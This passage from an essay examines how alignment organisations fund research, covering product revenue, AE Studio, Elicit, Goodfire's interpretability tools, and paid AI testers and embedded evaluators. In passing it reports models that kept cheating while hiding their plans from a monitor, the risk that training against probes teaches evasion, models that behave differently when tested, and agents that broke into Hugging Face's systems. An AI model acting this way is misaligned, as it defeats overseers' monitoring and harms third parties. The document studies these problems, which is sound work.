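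### How much a company has to sell

Suppose an organisation's research costs $6 million a year, and it keeps 30% of its sales revenue after paying all the costs of its product. It needs $20 million of sales a year ($6 million ÷ 0.30) to fund the research.

| Item | Amount per year |
|---|---|
| Sales | $20M |
| Servers and model use | −$5M |
| Product engineers and designers | −$5M |
| Sales staff, marketing and customer support | −$3M |
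| Premises, accounting and legal advice for the product | −$1M |
| Left for research | $6M |

The company could make $20 million a year from 400 business customers paying $50,000 each, or from about 83,000 people paying $20 a month. It would spend $14 million on the product, more than twice as much as on research. If staff costs were split the same way, most of its employees would not work on alignment.

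If only 10% of sales remained, the company would need $60 million of sales to pay for the same research. Software sellers often quote their gross margin, which is much higher than the share left for research because it excludes the cost of developing and selling the product. In the example, the gross margin is 75% if servers and model use are the only costs of serving customers, but only 30% of sales is left for research.

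If a third of Conjecture's 22 staff worked on products, about 15 did not, and at $200,000 each they would have cost $3 million a year. A product with a 30% margin would have needed $10 million of annual sales to pay them, about as much as the company had raised in total. Conjecture would have needed almost $670 million of annual sales to replace the $200 million a year it mentioned in 2022.

The money left for research can also change more sharply than sales do. If sales in the example fall by a fifth, to $16 million, spending on servers and model use falls with them, to $4 million. But the company still needs the same engineers, sales staff and premises, which cost $9 million. That leaves $3 million for research, half the previous amount.

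A supplier's price increase can have a similar effect. If $4 million of the original $5 million pays for a rented model and the model's developer raises its price by half, research loses $2 million, a third of its budget. A product therefore replaces the risk of losing a major donor with several new risks, and the organisation still needs a reserve.

The company could also spend the same $6 million on growth. If it wants to double its sales, it will probably need to hire more salespeople and engineers before the extra income arrives, and investors who hope for a tenfold return will usually want it to do so. The founders can promise to start paying for research once the company is larger, but they will face the same choice then.

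A new company depends on investment until it has profits to share, and some investments are very small. Coordinal, a start-up that came out of the MATS training programme, spent most of the first half of 2025 applying for grants and building demonstrations, but won no grants. In exchange for a right to future shares, one funder then gave it $125,000, which would pay for one researcher at $200,000 a year for seven and a half months. After two separations between co-founders, Coordinal made a last attempt to release its software in early 2026 and then wound down.

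### Why product work crowds out research

Even if a company reaches $20 million of sales, its staff may do less research than the founders intended. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom (1991) explained why in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, a paper about jobs that combine several tasks. In one of their examples, paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores encourages the teachers to prepare pupils for the test and to neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the test does not measure.

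In the simplest version of their model, a worker divides time between two tasks, and an extra hour on either is equally tiring. Suppose one task is product work and the other is research. Let *b₁* be the worker's expected pay from an extra hour on the product, and *b₂* the expected pay from an extra hour of research. If *b₁* is larger, moving an hour from research to the product raises expected pay by *b₁* − *b₂* and is no more tiring, so the worker keeps moving hours until none are left for research. The worker spends time on both tasks only if *b₁* = *b₂*.

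The employer could raise *b₂*, the reward for research, but it can judge research only by unreliable signs, such as the number of papers or the opinions of colleagues. Tying pay to these signs makes the worker's income depend partly on luck, and a cautious worker wants to be compensated for that risk. In the model this compensation is ½*r*(*b₂*)²*σ²*, where *r* measures how much the worker dislikes risk and *σ²* measures how unreliable the signs are. If *σ²* doubles, the employer must pay twice as much compensation for the same *b₂*.

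When research is almost impossible to measure, rewarding it costs more than it achieves, and the best *b₂* is zero. An employer that needs both tasks must then also set *b₁* to zero and pay a fixed salary. Holmström and Milgrom assume that people will do some work without a bonus. A worker on a fixed salary has no financial reason to prefer the product to research.

A software company can pay fixed salaries, but it can't remove every reward for product work. Sales figures arrive every week, customers complain when something breaks, and investors ask how fast the company is growing. A project on how AI systems might deceive their overseers may go two years without producing anything an outsider can judge. If an important customer's system fails, the founders will probably ask their best engineer to leave the research for a week to fix it. Each such decision can be sensible, but together they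 can stop the research without anyone intending to.

As a remedy, Holmström and Milgrom also suggest dividing the tasks between different people, so that some workers do the easily measured tasks for strong rewards and others do the rest on a fixed salary. Conjecture's separate product teams fit this advice well. The separation keeps individual researchers from having to split their effort between two jobs. But the founders still have to divide one budget and their own limited time between research and the product, for example when they decide whether to hire another researcher or another salesperson.

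Grants can take time away from research for the same reason, as Conjecture found when it spent months making its work easier for alignment funders to follow. But those funders might ask for evidence of progress once or twice a year, while customers decide every month whether to keep paying. A product is therefore likely to take more time away from research than grants do, especially when the company is short of money.

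### AE Studio and Ought

AE Studio, a Los Angeles consultancy that builds software for other companies, could pay for alignment research without inventing a product. It had grown without venture investors before it took up alignment. Clients pay for the work as it proceeds, so a consultancy can earn money in its first months. It can also use whichever AI model suits the client, which avoids much of the problem that the critics saw in Conjecture's plan.

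Consulting is usually less profitable than successful software because each additional project needs more staff. Suppose a consultant brings in $250,000 a year and costs the firm $210,000, including a share of its offices and management. The firm keeps $40,000 per consultant, so it needs five consultants to pay for one researcher at $200,000. Research costing $6 million a year would need 150 consultants and $37.5 million in sales. These are not AE Studio's figures, but they illustrate why a consulting firm has to be large before it can support more than a few researchers.

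AE Studio has said its consulting is mostly unrelated to alignment so far, and hopes that alignment will one day make up most of it. One advantage of the current arrangement is that clients buying an ordinary app have no opinion about which alignment question the researchers should study. But the research brings in none of the income that pays for it. If clients disappear in a recession, the owners can cut research without losing sales, while cutting consultants would reduce their income further.

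The firm's staff have also argued for more alignment start-ups. Like the BlueDot essay, they argue that customer feedback is valuable. If founders can't tell whether their work on the whole alignment problem is succeeding, the staff advise them to choose a smaller problem. They recommend consulting as training because it makes people answer directly to users. They expect most start-ups to fail but think the few successes could matter a great deal.

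They acknowledge the serious objection that customers will reward methods that work on present-day AI but may fail on more capable systems. They reply that researchers can probably detect when a method starts to fail, that such a failure would be more convincing than a theoretical warning, and that repeated improvement might turn a weak idea into one that lasts. This reply is reasonable for faults that appear gradually, but much less reassuring about deception, because a system that has learned to hide its aims might pass the tests meant to reveal the failure.

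Ought, a non-profit research laboratory in San Francisco, built a product that was much closer to its research. The laboratory studied how to break a difficult question into small steps so that people could check an AI system's reasoning as well as its final answer. It applied this idea to reading scientific papers in Elicit, a research assistant that uses language models to find relevant papers, summarise them and extract the main facts. Users can compare each summary with the original text. Researchers who used Elicit were also testing whether Ought's approach worked on real questions.

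In 2023 Ought spun Elicit out as a public benefit corporation, a US for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. Ought's founder, Andreas Stuhlmüller, became Elicit's chief executive. Elicit could now sell shares to investors and offer them to employees, and the product no longer depended on research grants.

Conjecture had planned to keep its products and use the profits for research. A spin-out instead moves the product, and often the people who know it best, out of the research organisation and into a new company, whose profits belong to the company and its shareholders. The non-profit receives some of the money only if it keeps shares or the company has agreed to pay it a royalty. A non-profit that kept a fifth of a company worth $100 million would hold $20 million in shares, but it could not use them to fund researchers' salaries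 until somebody bought them or the company paid a dividend. It also has to secure its stake before the company raises money, because new investors have little reason to give the non-profit part of their future profit.

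## Can interpretability be sold as a tool or a service?

Ought developed Elicit from its research, but Elicit's customers pay for help reading scientific papers. A company that sells interpretability sells the research methods, so work for a customer can also improve the tools that alignment researchers use. Conjecture listed selling interpretability as one of its three options in 2022 but never built a business on it. Goodfire, a San Francisco company that started in 2024, has raised about $207 million to build one. Investors evidently expect a great deal from interpretability, but there is much less evidence about what customers will pay for it.

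### Goodfire's beginnings

Eric Ho co-founded RippleMatch, a recruiting company whose customers included about a tenth of the Fortune 500. He left in 2023 because he worried about catastrophic risks from AI, and late that year he published a list of businesses that an alignment company could build. They included testing software, red-teaming, audits, monitoring and expert data labelling. Ho argued that investors' money would let such a company grow beyond what donors could support. He guessed, by analogy with finance and cybersecurity, that risk and compliance would eventually take a mid to high single-digit percentage of spending on AI. At 5%, such companies would receive $5 billion of every $100 billion spent on AI.

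Interpretability software was also on the list, though Ho thought it was quite early for the field. He expected a seller to give the software away and charge large companies for security, support and services. Researchers would use it, as would companies that had to explain their models' decisions, perhaps to satisfy a regulator.

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, warned in reply that founders can easily justify each step towards profit as good for growth or recruitment. After several such steps, some investors and staff are there only for the product, so the founders can no longer turn back. Hobbhahn still thought profitable safety work was possible, though hard, for a company whose business and mission required the same work.

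Ho founded Goodfire with Dan Balsam, RippleMatch's first engineer, and Tom McGrath, who had started Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability (reverse-engineering trained models) team. Deng (2024), in *Goodfire raises $7M seed*, described the company as a public benefit corporation that aimed to reduce catastrophic risks. Goodfire later announced two larger funding rounds in *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* and *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*.

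| Date | Amount | Lead investor | Product at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | $7M | Lightspeed | Tools for inspecting and editing a model's behaviour |
| April 2025 | $50M | Menlo Ventures | Ember, a platform meant to work with any model |
| February 2026 | $150M, at a valuation of $1.25 billion | B Capital | A "model design environment" for training, monitoring and scientific discovery |

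Anthropic joined Goodfire's 2025 funding round, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called mechanistic interpretability one of the best bets for making models understandable. Anthropic invested only $1 million, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购* (IT之家), so the endorsement probably mattered more than the money.

All $207 million is investment, and none of the three announcements gives a sales figure. If investors would value a mature software company at ten times its yearly sales, Goodfire would need sales of $125 million a year to justify its February valuation, or 125 contracts of $1 million each. Only a handful of companies build frontier models. When Ho wrote his list, he thought the market for selling them red-teaming, tests and labelled data was small, though each customer might pay a lot. The same seems true of interpretability.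 Goodfire therefore needs either very large contracts with a few developers or many customers elsewhere.

Goodfire's product has changed along with its funding. Ember gave programmers direct access to a model's internal features, and Goodfire published demonstrations on Meta's openly released Llama models. The February 2026 announcement describes a platform that Goodfire's researchers use with a small number of partners, and does not mention Ember. By September 2026, the website menu on Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) listed a product called Silico, in versions for language models, life sciences, and robotics and vision. In *Announcing our SOC 2 Type II Compliance*, about an outside audit of its data security, Goodfire asks anyone who wants to use Silico to get in touch.

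Goodfire seems to have moved from a tool that programmers could use alone towards a service that includes its researchers' time. Such a service is easier to sell to a hospital or bank with no interpretability staff but, like AE Studio's consulting, it needs more staff for each new client.

### What the customer buys

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and processes them in a series of layers. At each layer, it represents each token as a list of numbers called activations, *h*. A model with eight billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) might have 4,096 activations per token at each layer. An interpretability platform copies some of these lists while the model runs.

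The separate numbers in *h* are hard to interpret because a single neuron usually contributes to several unrelated features. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that rewrites *h* as a much longer list, *f*, and then tries to rebuild *h* from it:

*f* = ReLU(*W₁h* + *b₁*)

*ĥ* = *W₂f* + *b₂*

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the weights *W* and offsets *b* so that the rebuilt *ĥ* stays close to *h* while most entries of *f* are zero. If this works well, each nonzero entry stands for something a person can name, such as legal language or a street address. Researchers name an entry by reading the texts that make it large.

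A probe answers a narrower question, such as whether a passage contains personal data. It calculates

*p* = σ(*w*·*h* + *b*)

where *w* is a list of weights, *b* is an offset, and σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The customer supplies examples with the right answers, and training finds the *w* and *b* that fit them best. To take a toy case with two activations, let *h* = (2, 1), *w* = (1.5, −0.5) and *b* = −1. The sum is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, and σ(1.5) is about 0.82, so the probe gives an 82% chance that the passage contains personal data. A probe can also read *f* in place of *h*.

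Steering changes the activations while the model is producing its answer:

*h′* = *h* + α*d*

Here *d* is the direction for a feature, and α sets how hard to push. With *d* = (−1, 0) and α = 2, the toy activations become (0, 1) and the probe's estimate drops to about 18%. In a real model, a moderate push can change the tone or subject of an answer, while a very strong one tends to produce nonsense.

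Probes add little computation because they use activations the model has already computed. A model needs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, or 16 billion for the eight-billion-parameter model. A probe on 4,096 activations adds about 8,200. A sparse autoencoder with 65,536 features adds about 540 million, a little over 3%. The usual alternative is to have a second model check the text. A second model of the same size needs another 16 billion operations per token, plus more to process its own instructions and write a verdict.

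The saving matters most to customers with a lot of traffic. If a probe costs $50,000 to build and saves a tenth of a cent per conversation, it pays for itself after 50 million conversations. A shopping site could reach that number within a year, but a law firm never would.

The customer also needs access to *h*. A company that rents a closed model through an API normally receives only the text. It can run a small open model over the same text and apply the probe to that model, but then it has to pay for a second model, and the probe doesn't read the activations of the model that wrote the answer.

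### What customers have used it for

Rakuten, the Japanese online retailer, used Goodfire's probes to find personal data in messages to its AI assistants. It couldn't use customers' real data for training, so the probes had to learn from invented examples and then work on real messages, some of them in Japanese. Goodfire reported an F1 score of 96%, a measure that combines the share of real cases a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. The small language model that the probes ran on scored 51% when the researchers asked it to find the personal data itself.

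The model evidently had information in its activations that it did not use when asked directly. But the 51% is a weak baseline, since a company that cared about privacy could ask a stronger model. The technology still suits Rakuten's case well, because the traffic is heavy, the question is narrow, and Rakuten itself suffers if personal data leaks.

Goodfire's work in biology has a different purpose. One of its first customers was Prima Mente, a healthcare AI start-up (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Prima Mente had trained a model on chemical marks on DNA that affect how genes work, and it wanted to know what the model relied on to detect Alzheimer's disease. Goodfire traced the predictions largely to the lengths of DNA fragments in the blood and called this a new class of biomarkers. Goodfire's funding announcement gives no accuracy figures, and a biomarker becomes useful to doctors only after other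 groups have confirmed it in new patients. The Arc Institute has used Goodfire's tools on Evo 2, its DNA model, and Goodfire has a similar project with the Mayo Clinic on genome models.

These customers are buying scientific discoveries, which have little to do with the safety of AI systems. Better methods for interpreting a DNA model may also help with language models, since the mathematics is much the same. But a biology customer will not ask whether a language model is deceiving its overseers. If biology comes to provide most of Goodfire's income, the company will face the pull that Hobbhahn described.

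### Simpler methods

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which McGrath had started, published discouraging results on sparse autoencoders in March 2025. The team tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including disguised requests unlike those in the training data. A simple linear probe on the model's activations was almost perfect. Probes that used a small number of autoencoder features did clearly worse on the unfamiliar requests, and retraining the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team then made sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

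One possible reason for this is that the rebuilt *ĥ* never quite equals *h*, so *f* leaves out some of the information in *h*, and a probe that reads *f* cannot recover it.

A customer can often replace steering with an instruction in the prompt. In *AxBench* (2025), Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues compared ways of getting two of Google's Gemma models to include a given concept in their answers. Prompting worked best and further training came second, while steering with sparse autoencoders was not competitive. Atticus Geiger, a co-author, has since worked on Goodfire's research.

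Both studies began with a concept the researchers could already name. If a customer can describe what it wants to detect and has labelled examples, it can train a probe directly. A sparse autoencoder is more useful when nobody knows what to look for, because it finds candidate features without labelled examples. Prima Mente was in that situation, which may be why some of Goodfire's best-known results are in biology.

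Probes have worked much better in practice. In January 2026, Google DeepMind described probes it had developed to catch misuse of its Gemini models. The early versions often failed on long inputs, so the team redesigned them. It got the best balance of cost and accuracy by letting probes handle most cases and passing the doubtful ones to a language model. In September 2026, Goodfire reported probes that detect reward hacking, where a model gets a high score by cheating instead of doing the task.

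These successes show that interpretability can be useful, but they also make it harder to sell. A competent engineer can write a linear probe in an afternoon, and Google built Gemini's without an outside supplier. Goodfire can still charge for the things a probe needs, such as good training examples, tests on unfamiliar data and software that handles very large models. Storing the activations from just one layer of a small model, at 4,096 per token and two bytes each, takes about eight terabytes for a billion tokens. Many companies would rather pay someone else to manage this.

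### Using interpretability during training

Besides detectors, Goodfire hopes to sell a method it calls intentional design, which would use interpretability to control what a model learns. Developers normally reward a model for good outputs and watch its overall scores, without knowing what caused a change. Goodfire argues that they could instead find and correct the parts of the model that cause an unwanted behaviour.

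Its main example is reducing hallucinations, false statements that a model makes up. Goodfire's researchers built probes that estimated, from the model's activations, whether a claim was likely to be false. They used these estimates as rewards in reinforcement learning on an open Gemma model with 12 billion parameters, so that it learned to correct or withdraw doubtful claims. Hallucinations fell by about half. Any company with a customer-service assistant would understand the value of that, so it is much easier to sell than a map of a model's features.

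The method worries many alignment researchers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped found the field, argued in 2022 that training against a detector of bad thoughts partly improves a model's thoughts and partly makes the bad ones harder to detect. Suppose a model makes 100 false claims in a test and a probe catches all of them. After training against the probe, it flags only 20 claims, but people who check the answers find 60 false ones. The model makes fewer false claims than before, but the probe now misses 40 of them.

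OpenAI observed something similar in 2025. Its researchers trained a model on programming tasks while a second model read its written reasoning and penalised any stated plan to cheat. With enough of this training, the first model stopped writing down such plans but kept cheating. The second model monitored text, which a model can easily reword, instead of activations. But training changes activations too, so a model trained against a probe could also learn to evade it.

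Goodfire's answer is partly the design of the hallucination experiment. The probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processed text written by the model in training. The model in training therefore could not lower the probes' estimates by rearranging its own activations. It could do so only by writing something different, and admitting doubt is probably easier to learn than a phrasing that fools the frozen copy. As a further safeguard, a developer can keep some detectors out of training and check afterwards whether they still agree with human judges.

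This answer is fairly convincing for hallucinations, because people can check a factual claim against other sources and see whether a probe has stopped working. Deception is harder to check, because a frozen copy of a weaker, earlier model may not detect a deceptive plan in text that a more capable model has written, and human judges may miss it too. Some phrasings may also evade the probe, and long training gives the model many chances to find one.

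Customers' purchases will not settle this dispute. A company can count its assistant's false answers and will pay to reduce them. It cannot easily tell when a detector for a rarer, more dangerous behaviour has become less reliable, and most of the resulting harm would fall on other people. The decision about when to train against a detector therefore depends on how cautious Goodfire and the developers it works with are.

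### Frontier developers as customers

The largest reported offer for interpretability came from OpenAI. In the summer of 2026, the company was trying to understand why its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI's leaders, including Sam Altman, spoke to Goodfire several times. According to IT之家's summary of the story, a senior OpenAI manager proposed either buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion or making some other commercial arrangement. The account comes from unnamed people with knowledge of the talks.

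Goodfire and OpenAI did not agree on a sale. Goodfire's managers reportedly thought that an independent company selling to several AI developers could be worth more in the long run. Independence also seems better for alignment, since a developer that owned Goodfire could keep its tools for itself. But refusing the sale raises investors' expectations. A sale at $5 billion would have roughly quadrupled the value of the February investors' shares within a year. To give them a tenfold return, Goodfire must become worth about $12.5 billion, which will require large revenue.

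On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire as one of four outside assessors, with Apollo Research, METR and Transluce. Goodfire's researchers will work inside OpenAI, analysing its models during training runs for faults and unintended behaviour. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI's researchers are the main audience for the findings, though Goodfire will also publish what it learns.

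thezvi writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this looks a lot like contract work. That description fits, and this is the service Goodfire most needs to sell. A developer that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run has good reason to pay for early warning of a fault. It cannot free-ride on what other developers buy, because the finding concerns its own model. The work is also done on frontier models, where alignment researchers most want interpretability to succeed.

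Transluce, a research lab that also builds tools for understanding models, will examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Because it is a non-profit, it can release its tools freely.

Guide Labs, a smaller start-up in San Francisco, builds models to be interpretable from the start. In February 2026 it released Steerling-8B, an open language model with eight billion parameters that makes its predictions through concepts people can inspect and adjust. A bank that used it could see these concepts without asking a frontier developer for access. But the bank would have to give up much stronger models, and Guide Labs has to compete with the companies that make them, as Conjecture would have had to. Goodfire, by contrast, can work with whatever model a customer already uses, if someone gives it access to the activations.

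## Who pays for tests and audits, and does the payer influence the result?

Goodfire is one of several organisations that now examine AI models inside the companies that build them. Testing is probably the easiest alignment skill to sell, because developers cannot free-ride on each other's tests. But outsiders also want to rely on the tests, and the company with the most to lose from a bad result often chooses the tester, pays the fee and controls access to the model.

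### What testers sell

AI developers buy evaluations of their own models, often just before a release. A tester may spend several weeks looking for signs that a model deceives its users or could help someone build a weapon, then write a report. The developer can use the report to fix the model, and may cite the findings in its system card, the document it publishes about the model's abilities and risks.

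Companies that use AI buy protection for their own systems, either red-teaming or software that watches a system and blocks dangerous actions.

In a formal audit, the auditor compares a company's conduct with a written standard, such as a law or the company's own safety policy. Regulators, investors and the public are the main readers of the auditor's report.

| Service | Buyer | What the buyer gets | Price |
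|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | AI developers | A report on what a model can do or tends to do | Private contracts; some non-profits charge nothing |
| Security testing and monitoring | Companies that use AI, and some developers | A list of weaknesses, or software that blocks attacks | Mostly private contracts; some basic tools are free |
| Formal audit | AI developers that a law or promise obliges to have one | An opinion on whether the company meets a standard | No settled market price yet |

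Staff costs give a rough idea of how much money an evaluation must bring in. Apollo Research announced in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that six of its staff would work inside OpenAI for four months, which adds up to two person-years. The hypothetical organisation with 15 staff and a $4 million annual budget spends about $267,000 per person a year, so a job of this size would cost it about $530,000.

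The organisation would have to charge more if it wanted evaluations to fund other research. Suppose nine of its staff do paid evaluations and six do administration or research that no client pays for. Nine people can complete four and a half such evaluations a year, so each would have to bring in almost $900,000 to cover the whole budget.

### How Apollo Research added a product

Apollo started in 2023 and focused on scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues aims its developers did not intend. Donors paid for much of its early work. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, recommended a grant to Apollo in June 2023 and later another of about $2.2 million for general support. Apollo tested OpenAI's o1 model before its public release in 2024 and, according to *About Apollo*, ran evaluations for all the major AI developers in 2025.

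In January 2026 Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, because it expected demand for its evaluations to outgrow what a non-profit could supply. It also raised money from investors, led by the venture firm 50Y, to build products. Another investor, Macroscopic, also makes grants for AI safety. Apollo set up a separate product team, in line with Holmström and Milgrom's theory, and kept some philanthropic money for its governance work and part of its research.

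Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, explained the reasoning in *The case for AGI safety products*, which uses AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean systems that can carry out long research projects on their own. Like Goodfire's Ho, he compared AI safety with computer security, which accounts for about 5–10% of IT spending. He also expected that an organisation might usefully spend $10–100 million on computing for automated safety research in 2026 or 2027, and guessed that investors would provide the money faster than donors.

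The case for doing safety work in a for-profit company depends on whether the company learns things from today's customers that will still apply to much more capable systems. Hobbhahn thinks this is likely for monitoring, though he says nobody has verified it in practice. He advises against the for-profit route for theoretical research and most governance work. He also warns that developers who buy safety evaluations will ask for more profitable work, such as capability tests and environments for training models.

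Apollo's product, Watcher, monitors coding agents, which are AI programs that write and run software with little supervision. It can stop an agent from leaking a password or deleting a company's servers. Apollo introduced it in February 2026 with Tailscale, a networking company, and later made it free for anyone to install, as *Watcher is now self-serve* explains. Teams that want to run it on their own servers have to contact Apollo.

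A free product attracts users quickly, but Apollo's servers do the grading, so each user costs it money. If 10,000 free users cost $5 a month each, Apollo would spend $600,000 a year on them and need 12 companies paying $50,000 each to break even. It would need more sales than that before Watcher could fund any research.

Watcher also competes with monitors that Anthropic and OpenAI have built into their own coding agents, and Apollo has tested both. Apollo Research's *AI Agent Monitoring* dates the OpenAI test to September 2026 and reports that the two companies are working to fix the weaknesses Apollo found. Apollo might win customers for Watcher if the developers' monitors look weak, but it also needs those developers to keep hiring it. There is no sign that these incentives influenced either test, and people who can build a good monitor are often the best able to attack one. Buyers comparing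 monitors should still know that Apollo sells one.

In October, Apollo announced that it was moving from outside tests of monitors towards embedded evaluations. Developers were still central to its plans nine months after it launched its product arm.

### Gray Swan and Alice

Two other companies mainly sell security, and both raised large sums in 2026. Gray Swan, which came out of Carnegie Mellon University, raised $40 million in May from investors led by Wing Venture Capital and Madrona (Gray Swan, 2026). Alice, an Israeli company, raised $140 million in August, led by Apax Digital (Dina, 2026, *Alice raises $140mn to stress-test the models Anthropic and Google ship*).

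Gray Swan grew out of its founders' research on how attackers make AI systems misbehave. It sells Cygnal, which blocks dangerous behaviour while a system runs, and Shade, which automatically attacks a customer's system to find weaknesses. It also runs Arena, a continuous competition in which more than 15,000 people try to break AI models. The competition has produced over a million example attacks, which Gray Swan uses to train Cygnal and Shade.

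Under its former name, ActiveFence, Alice spent eight years cataloguing harmful online material. It now uses that archive to attack models for Anthropic, Google and Cohere before release. It also sells companies tests and controls for the AI systems they already run.

Both companies therefore serve developers and ordinary businesses, and their work for developers helps them sell to the businesses. Gray Swan, which has more than 20 customers, advertises that 11 recent system cards cite it. A bank's security manager who cannot judge the technology may reasonably trust a firm that OpenAI and Anthropic use. Losing a developer would therefore cost Gray Swan more than that developer's fee.

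Reports of Alice's valuation range from $700 million to almost $1 billion. By the rule of thumb used above for Goodfire, ten times yearly sales, Alice would need to sell $70–100 million a year to justify that valuation, probably mostly to ordinary businesses.

A bank that pays Alice to attack its assistant wants to hear about every weakness. A developer that uses a test privately to improve its model wants much the same. But when the developer also shows the result to regulators or the public, it can benefit more from a report that lists fewer weaknesses.

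Confidentiality makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether the payer influences the result. Alice's chief executive, Noam Schwartz, would not tell Bloomberg which models his company had tested. Personal ties can matter as well as fees. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder and chief scientist, joined OpenAI's board in 2024, while Gray Swan tested models from OpenAI and other developers.

### Laws and promises that create customers

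Developers buy many tests voluntarily, but laws can make independent assessment a regular expense. Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits of frontier developers from 2028. With a yearly requirement, auditors can plan ahead and hire staff because they can expect to be paid again the next year.

*AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a CNBC article republished by Formosa Deportiva, reports that California's governor signed two bills in September 2026. One creates a framework for independent verification organisations, which are private bodies that assess AI systems with the state's recognition. The other creates a state registry of AI auditors. A registry helps buyers find auditors and gives the state some control over who may use the title, but it does not by itself require anyone to buy an audit.

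In 2025 Fathom, a policy non-profit, proposed that the government license verification organisations to test whether developers meet safety criteria. In July 2026 Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would bring such organisations into federal law. OpenAI supports that part of the bill, and OpenAI and Anthropic backed California's two laws. Fathom's head, Andrew Freedman, warns that without government oversight, testers could come to depend on large AI companies for revenue and start "rubber-stamping stuff".

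The one-page White House accord of September 2026 encourages companies to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. It is voluntary, so it creates weaker demand for tests and audits than a legal requirement would. A company that ignored it would risk embarrassment, and one that wanted to comply cheaply could choose a small test by a friendly firm.

The developers' own promises have produced work sooner than the laws have. In September Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would give outside evaluators "employee-like access". Pressure on OpenAI grew in November, when California sued the company. According to ITPro, the attorney general claims that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control.

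There are few testers to meet the demand, but some are growing fast. Vals AI, a for-profit company that tests models on industry-specific tasks, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and raised $40 million. There are even fewer large buyers, so an auditor cannot easily replace one that leaves. If a firm audits five developers for equal fees, losing one cuts its income by a fifth.

### What embedded testers can see and publish

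Apollo argued for embedded evaluation in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Outsiders have usually tested the finished model shortly before release, but a model can do harm inside the company months earlier, as happened with the agents that broke into Hugging Face. How dangerous a model is also depends on the company's own monitors and procedures, which a tester with access only to the model cannot examine. And models sometimes behave differently when they recognise a test.

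By November 2026 several testers had begun or agreed such work, on different terms.

| Tester | Developer | Who pays | What the tester can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | METR's donors | Its findings, with narrow redactions |
| Faculty, Accenture's AI business | Anthropic | Anthropic | Less than METR; the work is at an early stage |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Apollo normally asks the tested company for a market-rate fee | Two reports, with redactions |
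| Transluce | OpenAI | Transluce's own funds; OpenAI covers computing | Findings on released models only |

NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three levels of access that Anthropic gives outside testers. At the lowest level, testers examine a narrow question and need permission to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is reviewing part of an Anthropic risk report on these terms. At the middle level, testers receive more information and can publish without permission, though Anthropic can require redactions. The highest level is METR's employee-like access, which excludes customers' data, legally privileged information and the design of the models.

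In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Anthropic pays Faculty directly because it considers the work urgent, but it thinks pooled or government money should fund evaluations in the long run. Its fee will be a tiny part of Accenture's income but could be most of a 15-person group's, so a rule against financial dependence may exclude small specialists unless somebody else pays them.

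METR takes no money from Anthropic, but Anthropic still influenced what the public could read of METR's findings. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which METR published on 5 November 2026, covers how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying this information could help other developers move faster.

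That is a serious reason for anyone worried about the capabilities race, but the redactions also mean that readers have to trust METR's judgement about evidence they cannot see. METR had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and to say whether its findings depended on the redacted material, so readers at least know how much they are relying on that judgement.

OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms for Transluce's six weeks of work on OpenAI's alignment tests. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who take part and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It can also take disagreements to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which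 will receive the complete report.

Apollo's team may talk to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation, according to *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR report carried by Boise State Public Radio. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objects that employees help outsiders discover what they have missed, and that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replies that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that they can ask to meet other staff.

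Apollo also cannot publish something it learned only from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined. The terms, as thezvi quotes them, let OpenAI ask for redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. These terms help protect the final report from censorship, but they help less when Apollo never thinks to ask a question because the right employee was not on the list.

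Employees may also hesitate to speak to assessors. In October OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, the firings give other employees a new reason to be careful.

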